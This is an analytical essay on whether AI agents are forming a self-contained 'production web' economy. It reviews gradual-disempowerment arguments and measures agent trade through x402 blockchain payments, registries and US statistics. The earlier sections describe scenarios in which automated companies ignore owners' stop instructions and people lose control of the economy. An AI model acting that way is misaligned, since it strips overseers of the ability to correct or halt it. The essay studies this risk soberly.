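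Even if all the income goes to people, it may go to very few of them. *Let them eat Nvidia chips* recounts an argument that ordinary people are increasingly shut out of AI investments because the companies stay private, and that only a global and highly progressive tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality. A commenter on the rough notes observed that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Selling shares to the public would remove that barrier, but people would still need money to buy them. The notes accept that economic power would become concentrated, and dispute only the claim that all people would lose it.

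### Rich people with little influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever but have little say in where the economy goes. In the absolute case, they can no longer secure what they need, because machines outcompete them for scarce resources. The 25% saver in the table illustrates both. The saver's wealth rises tenfold while their share falls to a thousandth of what it was, which is relative disempowerment. If the price of land and food then rose twentyfold, the saver would be poorer than at the start.

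Taxing machines and distributing the revenue would support people's incomes but make them more dependent on the state. Governments have needed their citizens to pay taxes, work and fight wars, which gave governments a reason to treat citizens well. A government that collected its revenue from automated companies and staffed its offices with software would need its citizens much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income from oil or a similar resource and so depend less on taxpayers. The comparison supports a tendency more than a rule, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

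Property rights also depend on the state. In the comments on the rough notes, Kulveit argued that people in Britain and the United States tend to overestimate how stable these rights are. The notes' author replied that everyone already depends on the state to enforce them, so a switch from wages to dividends changes little. But as another commenter answered, a worker who loses her savings can still work, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Without wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

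Kulveit also doubted that legal ownership guarantees control. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. A reader objected that the monarchy is a better analogy for a violent takeover than for a gradual loss of influence, because Charles I was executed, James II was overthrown, and later kings gave way with those examples in mind.

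David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, used a more fitting comparison in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but they mostly had no part in the huge new source of wealth that followed. They could keep their estates and still see their share of the economy shrink. Future owners might not make the same mistake, because an investor with a good AI adviser could buy into the new industries early, if the law allowed it.

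### What each side needs, and what it would expect to see

*Dos Capital*, a commentary on another debate about wealth after advanced AI, criticizes people in these arguments for often leaving their key assumptions unstated. The optimistic case here requires that the owners be people, that the software act for them when nobody is checking, and that courts and governments keep enforcing their claims. For people who own little, it also requires a government willing to redistribute. Critch's argument requires that companies that drop supervision gain enough of an advantage that others copy them before owners or regulators can agree to stop. Kulveit and colleagues can do without most of these assumptions. Their argument requires that governments and markets serve people less well when they no longer need human work, and that losses in one area make losses in the others harder to reverse.

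Kulveit complained more broadly in *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens* (February 2026) that economists often let the numbers in their models change while assuming that society keeps its present structure. The saving-rate calculation is open to this criticism because it assumes that whoever owns wealth at the start will still be able to use it at the end. It can show that thrift alone is a weak threat to human owners, but not that their property is secure.

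These positions lead to different expectations as trade between agents grows.

| | If ownership keeps people in control | If people stay rich but lose influence | If Critch's story is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | People hold nearly all claims, directly or through funds | People hold most claims on paper, but a falling share if AI systems can own property | People hold shares that no longer give them control |
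| Dividends | Companies pay, or reinvest with their owners' consent | Payments rise in dollars but fall as a share of output | Payments continue while companies need goodwill, then shrink |
| Taxes | Governments tax machine income and can raise the rate | Revenue holds up, but citizens have less say in its use | Countries cut rates to attract companies, or cannot trace the income |
| Control of spending | Owners can change budgets and stop purchases | Owners approve plans that they cannot assess | Instructions to stop have no effect, or cost too much to give |

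The volume of trade does little to distinguish the columns. As *by default capital will matter more than ever after agi* points out, many AI systems trading with one another would probably use prices whether or not people saw them.

An automated company that pays no dividends may still be following its owners' wishes. Amazon paid none in its first 25 years as a public company, yet its shareholders kept their votes and could sell their shares at a large profit. How companies respond when their owners ask for money would be more informative. If shareholders vote for a payout and the company pays, they still have some control, whatever it did in earlier years. If companies repeatedly say they can't afford a payout without falling behind their rivals, and the owners give in each time, that is closer to Critch's account of the boards.

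The same applies to agents that trade within a budget set by people. If nobody has changed the budget for a year, the owner could be content, or nobody could be paying attention. An owner who cuts it by half learns more, especially if purchases also fall by half and the business survives. In Critch's story, purchases could keep following the budget for a long time, because early automated companies still follow instructions, but fewer businesses would survive such a cut as competitors speed up.

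## What payment records show about agent trade in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders can see some of the payments agents make, but they rarely see what happens when an owner cuts an agent's budget. Each x402 payment on a public blockchain leaves a permanent record of the amount, the time and the two accounts involved, so researchers can count this part of agent trade almost completely. They can't observe who controls an account or whether an agent is using it. Estimates of the size of the trade differ by a factor of 100 or more, mostly because analysts handle these two unknowns differently.

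### Identifying the payments

The most detailed count, by Ling and colleagues, covers Base, a blockchain built by Coinbase, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. Over those 280 days, 491,587 accounts made 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. A rougher count for Solana, another blockchain, came to 49.5 million payments worth $9 million.

Deciding which transfers to count takes some judgement, because x402 buyers usually pay with signed transfers of USDC, a dollar-pegged coin, and other software makes signed USDC transfers too. Counting all signed USDC transfers on Base gives $772 million. Counting every USDC transfer by the addresses that relay x402 payments gives $42 billion, because those addresses also move large sums for unrelated businesses. Ling and colleagues counted only signed transfers that a known x402 intermediary, called a facilitator, submitted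 to the blockchain. Two separately maintained lists share 29 of the 30 facilitators, and the thirtieth handled only 0.01% of the payments, so the choice of list barely affects the total.

A small number of participants make most of the payments. The 112 busiest buyers account for half of them, and when Ling and colleagues grouped accounts that seemed to belong together, three groups accounted for half. There are also far fewer sellers than listings. In June 2026 Coinbase's catalogue of services for agents listed 25,163 offers on Base, from only 811 accounts. Of those accounts, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. Two operators had generated more than three quarters of the listings from templates, and together they had earned about $2,234.

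### Why honest agents look like fraudsters

Wash trading means making payments between accounts under one controller to make activity look larger than it is. Investigators learned to spot it on crypto exchanges and in digital art markets, where manipulators behave differently from ordinary traders. But honest agents show most of the usual warning signs too, such as identical payments from accounts with one source of funds. Methods that compare each trade with the prices on offer at the time also don't work, because x402 payments have no order book.

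Ling and colleagues therefore checked whether the sellers' takings went back to whoever had funded the buyers. They traced the transfers that funded the buyers and those that emptied the sellers' accounts. They then grouped two accounts into the same cluster if they shared a funder that paid almost nobody else, or if their addresses shared a pattern too unlikely to be a coincidence. An exchange that funds accounts all over the blockchain doesn't count as a shared funder.

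Timing still helps a little in telling real demand from scripts that only inflate a count. Real demand usually varies, while such a script can pay at perfectly regular intervals for months. But an agent that checks a price every ten minutes is just as regular, so Ling and colleagues didn't treat regularity as decisive.

### Fictitious, internal and unattributed payments

The clusters allowed Ling and colleagues to sort all 136.7 million payments by what the blockchain can prove about them.

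| | What the record shows | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | The buyer and seller are the same account, or no money ever leaves their cluster | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | The buyer and seller are in one cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The seller is outside the buyer's cluster, or the buyer has no known cluster | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

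More than 90% of the fictitious payments came from three accounts that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025. All three stopped within the same two seconds on 28 November.

The largest internal cluster belongs to an operator called lnpay. One funder supplied 337 accounts with $40 or $50 each, and those accounts made 31.6 million payments to a single receiving account. That account received $415,765 and sent 98% of it back to the funder. Ling and colleagues classed these payments as internal because a little money left the cluster.

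An internal payment can reflect real business. A company's customers might pay it by card, while the company uses the blockchain only to track what their agents consume. Ling and colleagues compare this to the internal ledger of a payment processor such as Stripe, which nobody would count as sales by shops. They also found that if all the clusters with the weakest evidence were really independent trade, fictitious and internal payments together would fall from 85% of the total to 72%.

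Ling and colleagues used a statistical model to classify the unattributed payments. Seven people judged from behaviour whether 500 buyers looked genuine, and the model was trained on the 438 cases with a clear verdict. It flagged 88% of the 457,400 unattributed buyers as behaving like manufactured ones. Ling and colleagues were right to leave this result out of their main estimates, because the model could only learn the judges' opinions, and the judges had the same difficulty telling honest agents from fake ones.

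### How much of the trade was independent

Independent trade, in which money passes between parties that don't share a controller, was worth at most $20.3 million over the 280 days. That figure is everything Ling and colleagues couldn't prove fictitious, and excluding the internal payments lowers it to $12.8 million. The low estimate is $187,861, the amount of unattributed money that demonstrably reached a seller in Coinbase's catalogue. The full range is therefore about $670 to $72,000 a day.

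The lower figure could still be too high, because a seller could fund a test buyer through an exchange and the blockchain would show no link between them. We also don't know how many of these buyers were agents. The figure could also be too low, because the catalogue leaves out private services, and some of the remaining millions may have paid for them. More blockchain data wouldn't narrow the range much, because the missing information, such as proof that a seller delivered something, has to come from outside the blockchain.

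Ling and colleagues measured how strongly each buyer's activity rises and falls over 24 hours, with 0 meaning the same rate around the clock. Among buyers with at least 50 payments, the median was 0.08 for the fictitious group and 0.12 for the internal clusters, but 0.79 for customers of services in the catalogue, whose purchases are more credible. This suggests that people start many of the tasks behind these purchases. It is only a hint, because software that made all its purchases in one afternoon would also score high. But it fits ordinary businesses using agents better than it fits companies that run without people.

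### The cost of manufacturing the count

Ling and colleagues estimated that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost facilitators about $356,000 in network fees, or a quarter of a cent per payment. They multiplied the average fee in a sample of 39 payments by the total number of payments. Fees vary with how busy the network is, so the estimate ranges from $96,000 to $554,000. A second estimate, from 612 payments spread over the whole period, was only $143,000.

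An operator who inflates the payment count needs money to pass around but gets nearly all of it back. In the lnpay cluster, all but $6,917 returned to the funder after 31.6 million payments. Operators have a reason to inflate the count because public rankings order services by completed payments, and promoters of some digital tokens cite high counts.

On 1 January 2026 Coinbase, the largest facilitator, began charging a fee for each payment. Daily payments fell by about 684,000, the largest sustained fall in the series. We would expect such a fall if much of the activity existed only because it was free. However, several large fleets shut down within days of the change, and Ling and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects. A fee could also deter genuine buyers making purchases worth a tenth of a cent.

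### Who buys from whom

A production web needs sellers that are also buyers, since its members supply one another. Ling and colleagues tested for this kind of trade in six ways, using a network of 536,690 accounts and 718,668 buyer-to-seller links.

| Test | Result expected if members trade with one another | Result on Base |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way flow | Many pairs of accounts pay each other | A score of 0.025, where 0 is chance and 1 means that every link runs both ways |
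| Sellers buying from sellers | Many accounts both buy and sell | 96% of the maximum score for a clean split into buyers and sellers |
| Routing through intermediaries | Money passes through chains of accounts | Almost none, and 20% of payments went to accounts that never paid anyone |
| Dense trading core | The busiest accounts trade heavily with one another | The most tightly linked group had 94 accounts, and none was a high-volume hub |
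| Shared buyers | Sellers have customers in common | On average, two of the 40 largest sellers shared 0.4% of their combined customers |
| Connectedness | Shared customers join the sellers into one market | The sellers formed 6 to 8 separate groups |

The network consists mostly of stars, in which one account at the centre receives payments from buyers that pay almost nobody else. The 20 largest stars contain 93% of all payments.

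This star shape doesn't prove that the trade is fake. A power company and its customers would form a star too, and Ling and colleagues make the same point about any service that bills by use. But even a star of real trade fits the production-web scenario poorly, because the seller at the centre isn't buying inputs from the other members.

The routing test is the closest to what the scenario requires. In a large self-contained economy, a steel company might never buy from its own customers, so few pairs of companies would pay each other directly. Money would still have to return through longer chains, for example from the steel company to a robot maker, then to a power company and back to the steel company. Base had almost no such loops.

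These results have two limitations. First, the tests of the busiest sellers mainly describe manufactured trade, because most of the top earners are at the centre of fictitious or internal clusters. This matters less for tests that count links between all accounts, since 93% of the buyers are in the unattributed group. Second, a seller can receive money in one account and pay its suppliers from another, or by card. A research agent that earns USDC and pays its model fees by bank transfer would appear to spend nothing. The tests are therefore good evidence against a self-contained economy within x402 on Base, but they provide little evidence about trade that uses several payment systems.

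Results for Solana can depend heavily on which payments analysts count. Ling and colleagues found that one seller took 65% of payments through known facilitators, and that 95% of buyers sent nearly all their payments to one seller. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), an analysis by a blockchain data company, counted all payments of up to a cent in which someone other than the buyer paid the network fee. It found over 800,000 on one day in August 2026, and no seller took more than 5.4% of them. Bitquery described Solana as the only blockchain that behaves like a market, but it was also least sure what it was counting there, because its rule also picks up spam.

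### More payments from fewer buyers

In the months when x402 grew fastest on Base, the growth was entirely intensive (each existing buyer made more payments) rather than extensive (more distinct buyers).

| Month | Buyers | Payments per buyer | Total payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 175,234 | 23 | About 4 million |
| November 2025 | 118,764 | 541 | 64.3 million |
| December 2025 | 46,791 | 920 | 43.0 million |
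| January 2026 | 14,581 | 832 | About 12 million |

Between October and December, the number of payments rose about elevenfold because payments per buyer rose fortyfold, while the number of buyers fell by 73%. November and December together account for 78% of payments in the 280 days.

Ling and colleagues argue that real adoption would have brought in more buyers. This is a good objection to reading the count as a sign of wide use. But the fall from October doesn't show that genuine customers left. Many of October's buyers came for PING, a digital token people could get by making x402 payments, and had little reason to stay afterwards. The number of genuine buyers could have risen unnoticed at the same time. The figures also count accounts rather than people, and one person can open thousands of accounts.

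Intensive growth wouldn't rule out a production web, because a few hundred automated companies trading more and more with one another would produce very similar totals. The evidence against a production web is that the money in the biggest clusters returned to the buyers' funders.

Later figures are similar to January's. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 11.6 million payments on Base, worth $639,049, in the 30 days to about 3 August 2026. The 16,892 buyers made an average of 689 payments each. The comparison with January is rough because Jin and colleagues used a shorter list of facilitators. A single very active account can also raise the average considerably. According to Bitquery, one account on Base began buying from one seller in mid-July and made 13.2 million payments in 52 days, about three a second. The seller sent only six transactions in that time.

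Jin and colleagues also found 84,314 sellers, five for every buyer, and took this as a sign of a broad market. Most of those sellers probably didn't last. Bitquery found that 80,642 accounts received a payment on Base in July, and fewer than 6% of them received one in August. But about three quarters of the 1,341 accounts with ten or more payments in July were still selling in August, as were 97% of the 95 accounts with at least 1,000. A lasting increase in the number of accounts with ten or more payments a month would be better evidence of growth than a rise in the total number of sellers.

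Sandmark's *Polygon Just Overtook Base in the Race for Real AI-Agent Payments* (2026) is the most optimistic report. It says that payment volume, excluding wash trading, has passed its earlier peak, mostly because of growth on another blockchain, Polygon. The significance of this depends on how the wash trading was filtered out. In August, Bitquery found 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent on Polygon, circulating between a few hundred buyers and a few dozen sellers and totaling $57,115. Another $87.4 million went to what seems to be a trading venue. A filter that removed only self-payments would leave both in the total.

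### How much of the trade comes from agents

Removing wash trading still leaves purchases by people and by simple scripts. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain company TRM Labs, tried to remove these as well. Hodge started with $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025, then left out accounts that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two buyers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This reduced the total by about half, to $25.6 million.

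Hodge then applied a loose and a strict test for agents. A buyer passes the loose test if a facilitator submitted its payments and they averaged under a dollar and varied in amount. To pass the strict test, the buyer must also have kept this up for months and either paid more than one seller or appeared in a public registry of agents. Under the strict test, agents accounted for 0.6% of the $25.6 million, or about $150,000 over roughly 16 months. Under the loose test, they accounted for 7.5%, or about $1.9 million.

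The requirement that amounts vary has the largest effect. Hodge assumed that an agent explores different services, while a script pays one price repeatedly. But many agents might have a single job and buy from one supplier, and Hodge acknowledges that the test would miss them. The test can also let in buyers that don't explore. The account that bought from one seller three times a second paid 183,820 different prices, so it would pass on price alone, although Hodge's earlier screen for bulk flows would probably remove it.

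The strict estimate is close to the $187,861 that Ling and colleagues traced to sellers in the catalogue. But Ling and colleagues selected payments by who received the money, while Hodge selected them by how the buyer behaved, so the two amounts could consist largely of different payments. Their similarity therefore isn't independent confirmation of either estimate.

Neither figure excludes sellers that simply charge a fixed price, so agent-only commerce through x402 is probably smaller than Hodge's estimates, unless the tests miss many single-purpose agents.

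Hodge also tracked what the payments were for. In late 2025, much of the money went to speculative tokens, and there was a burst of spending on one AI analysis service. A single payment contract dominated in the first half of 2026, and spending on AI services resumed in the middle of the year through an intermediary that routes agents' payments. The number of agents rose in spring and then fell back, while their spending stayed between about $5,000 and $11,000 a month. At that level, one new customer with a moderate budget could double the monthly total.

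### Faster spending and repeat funding

The blockchain analytics company Chainalysis takes a more positive view in *North America: Inside the Growth of Agentic Commerce*, released on 14 October 2026. According to Ishtiaque (2026), in *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*, the report counts about 138.5 million x402 payments on Base by the end of September. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports that the total was about 1,500 in mid-2025.

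This is a cumulative total, so it can rise even while monthly trade is falling. According to an earlier Chainalysis analysis, reported in Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*, the total had passed 100 million but growth had slowed in early 2026.

The newer measures track how people use their wallets. Grigera Naón reports that the median time from a wallet's first deposit to its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Around 90% of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days, up from about 71% a year earlier. Chainalysis interprets this as a sign that developers are giving agents budgets for ongoing work instead of trying them once.

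That may well be right, but someone running a fleet of fake buyers would produce the same pattern, because they would have no reason to open an account and leave it idle for 73 days. In one of the large clusters that Ling and colleagues studied, 70% of the buyers made their first payment on the same day. Some of the fall may also come from a change in who uses x402. Early users may have tried it with wallets they already owned, while later users opened new ones for it.

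Repeat funding has the same problem. In Ling and colleagues' data on buyers active for more than a week, those in the fictitious group lasted longest, with a median of 220 days between first and last payment, compared with 16 days for customers of advertised services. An operator who gets the money back can keep topping up the same wallets indefinitely. Chainalysis could make its measure much more informative by excluding wallets whose funder also receives money from the seller. If 90% of the remaining wallets still received new deposits, that would be good evidence that agents were doing something their owners valued.

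### Why the totals disagree

Ling and colleagues' total and the Chainalysis total clearly follow different counting rules, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth. Subtracting the first from the second would imply that buyers on Base made only 1.8 million payments between 23 June and the end of September 2026, but Jin and colleagues counted 11.6 million in 30 days of that period.

Adjustments for suspicious activity make comparisons even harder. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports an "adjusted" volume of $15.0 million across 109.6 million x402 payments since May 2025, well below the unscreened totals.

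| Source | What it counts | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Signed payments through 30 facilitators on Base, 280 days | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge | Payments through known facilitators on three blockchains since May 2025, before screening | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Chainalysis | x402 payments on Base to the end of September 2026 | 138.5 million | – |
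| Visa | x402 payments since May 2025, adjusted | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Jin and colleagues | Payments through 21 facilitators on Base, 30 days | 11.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Bitquery | All signed USDC transfers on five blockchains, August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

Bitquery's $2.59 billion is so large because 88% of it passed through a contract that moves USDC between blockchains. On Base alone, Bitquery counted $35.9 million in August, over 50 times what Jin and colleagues found in a period of about the same length. Bitquery's figure is higher partly because its rule includes shops. One payment processor handled 164,928 purchases, averaging $32 each, for 26 merchants, which looks more like people shopping than agents buying data.

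Most payments are small, but larger ones account for most of the value. Chainalysis found that more than 87% of x402 payments on Base were for less than 10 cents. crypto.news' *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base* reported that, in an earlier Chainalysis analysis, payments above $1 made up 95% of the value. Either the number of payments or their total value could therefore double while the other hardly changed.

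Labels in widely used data can hide these problems. Dune's *Agentic payments*, the documentation for a public dataset, classifies each x402 payment as commerce between businesses, with "high" confidence. The total for that category on Base in late 2025 therefore includes 27 million payments that three accounts made to themselves.

The latest of these figures are for September 2026. They can't show whether the card support that x402's new owners announced in July has started to move trade off the blockchain.

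### Registered agents and the jobs they do

Public registries offer another way to count agents. In January 2026 developers launched ERC-8004, a standard that gives an agent a permanent identity on a blockchain and lets its clients leave reviews. Agents could use it to check strangers before doing business with them, which they would need to do often in an economy without people.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every agent registration on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. Most of the roughly 173,000 registrations were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description and at least one live service, or roughly 12,000 agents in total. On Ethereum, the top 1% of owners held 58.5% of the identities, and nearly half of the agents had been registered in bulk.

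The reviews are even less reliable. Xiong and colleagues found that 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, showed signs of being coordinated fake accounts. On Base, removing those reviewers' feedback left 87% of the rated agents with no valid reviews. Creating or ruining a reputation there typically cost less than a third of a cent.

By August, Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities on 26 blockchains. About 5% advertised a service through the Model Context Protocol, a common way for language models to use outside tools. They sampled 605 wallets linked to such services and found that 445 had sent at least one transaction in 2026. That rate is much higher than expected from the registry as a whole, but the transactions include transfers and currency trades as well as any purchases from other agents. The growth since May is also uncertain, because Jin and colleagues' figure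 for Base is about 10,000 lower than the one Xiong and colleagues reported three months earlier. The two studies must count registrations differently.

A registry entry is weak evidence that a buyer is an agent, though Hodge's strict test accepts it as one sign. Anyone can register a script, and most genuine agents may never register.

None of these studies follows a job from one agent to another, such as from an agent that writes a report to one it hires to check the figures. ERC-8004 would make this possible, because a reviewer can attach the reference number of the x402 payment to a review. An analyst could then see who ordered the work, who did it, what it cost and whether the worker hired anyone else. But Xiong and colleagues found that reviews rarely refer to a verifiable interaction, so the registries don't yet show how often agents hire one another.

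## What company accounts and national statistics can show

Agents also spend money that never reaches a blockchain. Their owners pay monthly bills for language models and data, give them company cards and connect them to purchasing systems. Some agents use resources their own company already has, so nobody pays anything. Monthly billing, at least, is a far larger channel than x402, but outsiders have even more difficulty telling who made each decision.

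### Agent spending outside public ledgers

An agent that uses a language model usually runs up a bill that its owner pays monthly. Anthropic's revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 is only an upper limit on what agents spent there, because it includes spending by people who use Claude themselves. That revenue averages about $127 million a day, so the company took in as much in eight or nine hours as all x402 payments on Base were worth in 280 days. Even when an agent runs up the bill, a person has usually chosen the supplier, and the agent decides only how much to use. Data subscriptions are even harder to count, because when a company pays a flat annual fee, each extra query is free and the agent makes no purchase.

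Card payments have a different problem because an agent's purchase can look the same as a person's. ATXP's *Agentic Commerce Statistics 2026*, a vendor's guide to the available numbers, gives the example of cloud credits, where the card number, type of merchant and amount don't show whether the buyer was an agent or a human developer. This could change as agents get their own cards. EMARKETER's *Agentic commerce Trends & Statistics* reported in September 2026 that Mastercard had introduced AgentCard, which lets agents place orders within purchase limits and merchant rules. If only agents use such a card, its issuer can count their purchases but still won't know whether software made the sale.

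The widely quoted figures for online shopping mostly don't measure purchases completed by agents. According to MetaRouter's *Agentic Commerce Trends and Statistics for 2026*, Adobe found that traffic from AI tools to US retail sites in November and December 2025 had risen nearly eightfold from a year earlier, but Adobe counted visits, not orders. Morgan Stanley's figure of $190 billion to $385 billion in US online spending through agents is a forecast for 2030. According to State of AI's *Agentic commerce*, retailers had yet to disclose their first hard numbers on purchases completed by agents as of mid-2026. Those numbers will be useful, but they will mainly cover shopping for people, which is usually not agent-only.

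Company accounts provide no comparable figure for automated procurement. For decades, companies have used programs that reorder items such as screws when stock falls below a set level, and the supplier's computer may accept the order automatically. The buyer's accounts show the cost of the screws but not whether a person or a program ordered them. If an agent replaced the old program and began choosing between suppliers, the company would have delegated a real decision to software, but its accounts might look the same.

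Transfers inside a company are almost completely invisible in its published accounts. When a group of companies publishes combined accounts, it cancels out the sales between its members. An AI company's own agents may use large amounts of computing for research, but the cost appears in the same total as the cost of training new models.

### The statistics that Kulveit and colleagues propose

Kulveit and colleagues suggest statistics that would be more informative than payment totals. They want to track how much AI systems spend without supervision, what fraction of major company decisions AI mostly makes, and AI's share of GDP, separate from the shares of labour and capital. They would also compare the wealth of industries that rely heavily on AI with that of industries centred on people. All of these measures need careful definitions.

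AI's share of GDP is the most ambiguous measure. Suppose a law firm replaces a clerk who earned $100,000 with a model subscription that costs $10,000, and its fees stay the same. GDP doesn't change. The firm makes $90,000 more profit, and the AI company and its suppliers receive $10,000. AI's share of that $100,000 is 10% if it means what those companies earned, and 100% if it means what AI produced. If competition then forces the firm to pass its savings on to clients, the measured value of the AI's work falls from $100,000 to $10,000, although the work is the same. A statistical office could estimate the companies' earnings from their accounts, but to estimate the value of the work, it would have to guess what people would have charged for it.

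Unsupervised spending is the closest of the three to agent-only commerce, although it covers only the buyer. It is hard to measure because supervision comes in degrees. A manager who approves a monthly budget of $50,000 supervises the total but none of the purchases. A useful statistic would separate spending within a fixed budget from purchases that need individual approval.

 

The share of decisions made by AI raises a similar problem. If a manager accepts 98 of 100 recommendations, she has formally made all 100 decisions, but it isn't clear how many she really made. She may have stopped checking, or the recommendations may simply be good. One way to find out would be to slip in a few bad recommendations and see whether she rejects them.

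Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) wrote in *The Agentic Economy* that comparable global data were not available on the tasks companies delegate to AI or on how people override it. They used substitutes, such as corporate AI investment ($252.3 billion in 2024), AI adoption, industrial robots and the electricity use of data centres. They described these as preconditions and said they did not measure full delegation. Adoption, for example, does not show delegation, because a company could use AI in every department without letting it make any decisions.

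The main US series on income and spending don't separate agents' purchases from people's, though individual countries may have surveys that do. OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) addresses a different AI problem, which is what happens to official figures when AI systems reword them for users. It also recommends that statistical offices help set standards for non-official data. Such standards could eventually make agents' purchases easier to measure, since card networks and AI companies hold most of the relevant records. A survey of buyers alone would not be enough, because a company rarely knows whether a person or a program at its supplier accepted the order.

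### Labour's share of income

Kulveit and colleagues give two baselines from the present economy, in which people do most of the producing and buying. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, a share they call "remarkably stable" for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP.

Recent official figures for labour's share are lower. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts labour's share of output in nonfarm business at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In the third quarter it was 1.6% lower than a year earlier, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector*. A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of all US income, was 49.6% in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The annual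 figure fell from 53.0% in 2021 to 50.9% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*.

The 60% baseline comes from a different dataset with its own definitions, so neither number shows a drop from it. Each series has to be compared with its own past, and by that measure labour's share has fallen. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* notes that the nonfarm business figure was 63.9% in early 2000, about 11 percentage points higher than in mid-2026.

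Agents can't explain most of that fall. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the share in the second quarter of 2026 was 1.8% lower than a year earlier, which implies about 53.8% in the second quarter of 2025. The share had therefore already fallen by about 10 of the 11 points by the quarter in which Coinbase released x402. GDN Online lists weaker unions, the move of manufacturing jobs overseas and automation among the causes, and says AI may be a recent one.

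Workers' share of the country's income can be the same in two economies that have very little in common. International Business Times reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half of that income. But the Bureau of Economic Analysis table gives 49.5% for 1929 itself, when many farmers and shopkeepers worked for themselves. Their earnings don't count as employees' pay.

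Labour's share of income would also show the change late. If a production web with no workers grew to 1% of the US economy, or about $330 billion a year, and nothing else changed, employees' share of income would fall from 49.6% to 49.1%. The ordinary fall between 2024 and 2025 was the same size, so nobody could distinguish the web's effect from normal variation, even though the web would be thousands of times larger than x402.

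A large fall in labour's share would be easy to see but hard to interpret. The share would collapse in Critch's story, but it would also collapse if AI replaced most workers while people kept firm control of the companies. And it could stay high while people lost influence, if companies kept their staff on full pay but let software make the decisions.

### Consumers' share of spending

Consumer spending is still close to its baseline. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Personal Consumption Expenditures* gives an annual rate of $22.3 trillion for the third quarter of 2026, about 68% of a GDP of roughly $33 trillion.

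This share has been far less stable over the long run. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Shares of gross domestic product*, it rises from 74% in 1929 to 81.8% in 1932, then falls to 62.7% by 1941. Consumer spending made up more of GDP in the Depression because investment had collapsed, not because consumers had gained control of the economy. Rearmament later lowered the share.

The consumption share of GDP also misses most of what a production web would do. GDP leaves out goods that companies use up in making other goods, to avoid counting them twice. If agents bought a thousand times more data from one another to produce the same reports, the share would not change. It would fall only when the web began building factories and other equipment for itself, because those purchases count as investment. Even then, the share would not show whether software or people had ordered the investment,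 since an extra $1 trillion would lower it by about two points in either case.

Household spending's share of GDP does not show who chooses what consumers buy. If agents did everyone's shopping, that share could stay at 68% while people made hardly any of the individual buying decisions.

Early estimates are also too imprecise to reveal anything as small as current agent trade. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026) first put third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 3.4%. About a month later, the bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised this to 4.3%. The revision added about $70 billion to the annual rate of GDP, well over a thousand times the value of the x402 payments on Base.

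| Statistic | Recent US value | Why it could move without a production web | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of nonfarm business output | 52.8%, second quarter of 2026 | Weaker unions, offshoring, ordinary automation | A small web, or paid staff with no influence |
| Employees' share of national income | 49.6%, third quarter of 2026 | The same causes, and changes in self-employment | The same |
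| Consumers' share of GDP | About 68%, third quarter of 2026 | Recessions, wars, investment booms | Trade between producers, and agents that shop for people |

### Share trading and advertising auctions

Some markets have had enormous machine-to-machine trade for years, which makes them a useful control. Kulveit and colleagues mention trading as one of the few areas where people have already handed choices to algorithms. On a stock exchange, one program might split a pension fund's order into thousands of small purchases while another continually offers to buy and sell at slightly different prices. No person approves the individual trades. Most of these programs don't run on language models, so they aren't agents in the sense used here, but the trades otherwise fit the definition of agent-only commerce.

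Online advertising works similarly. When someone opens a web page, software auctions the advertising space, advertisers' software estimates what it is worth, and the winning advertisement appears, usually within a fraction of a second. Google and Meta sell most of their advertising through auctions, and together earned more than $400 billion from advertising in 2024.

Neither market has become a production web. People own the companies, set the budgets, choose the software's goals and can stop it. An advertiser can pause a campaign at any time, and US exchanges normally halt share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. Some of these controls are automatic. During the 2010 crash, an exchange's software paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. People had written that rule in advance, so they could still limit the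 machines without approving each trade.

Large volumes, rapid trading and a lack of human approval all occur in these markets without a production web, so seeing them among agents should barely change anyone's estimate of how likely one is. Comparing the value of trades with GDP is also a weak test. If $400 billion of shares changed hands each day, a year's trading would come to about $100 trillion, three times US GDP, but nearly all of it would be existing shares passing between owners, with hardly any new production.

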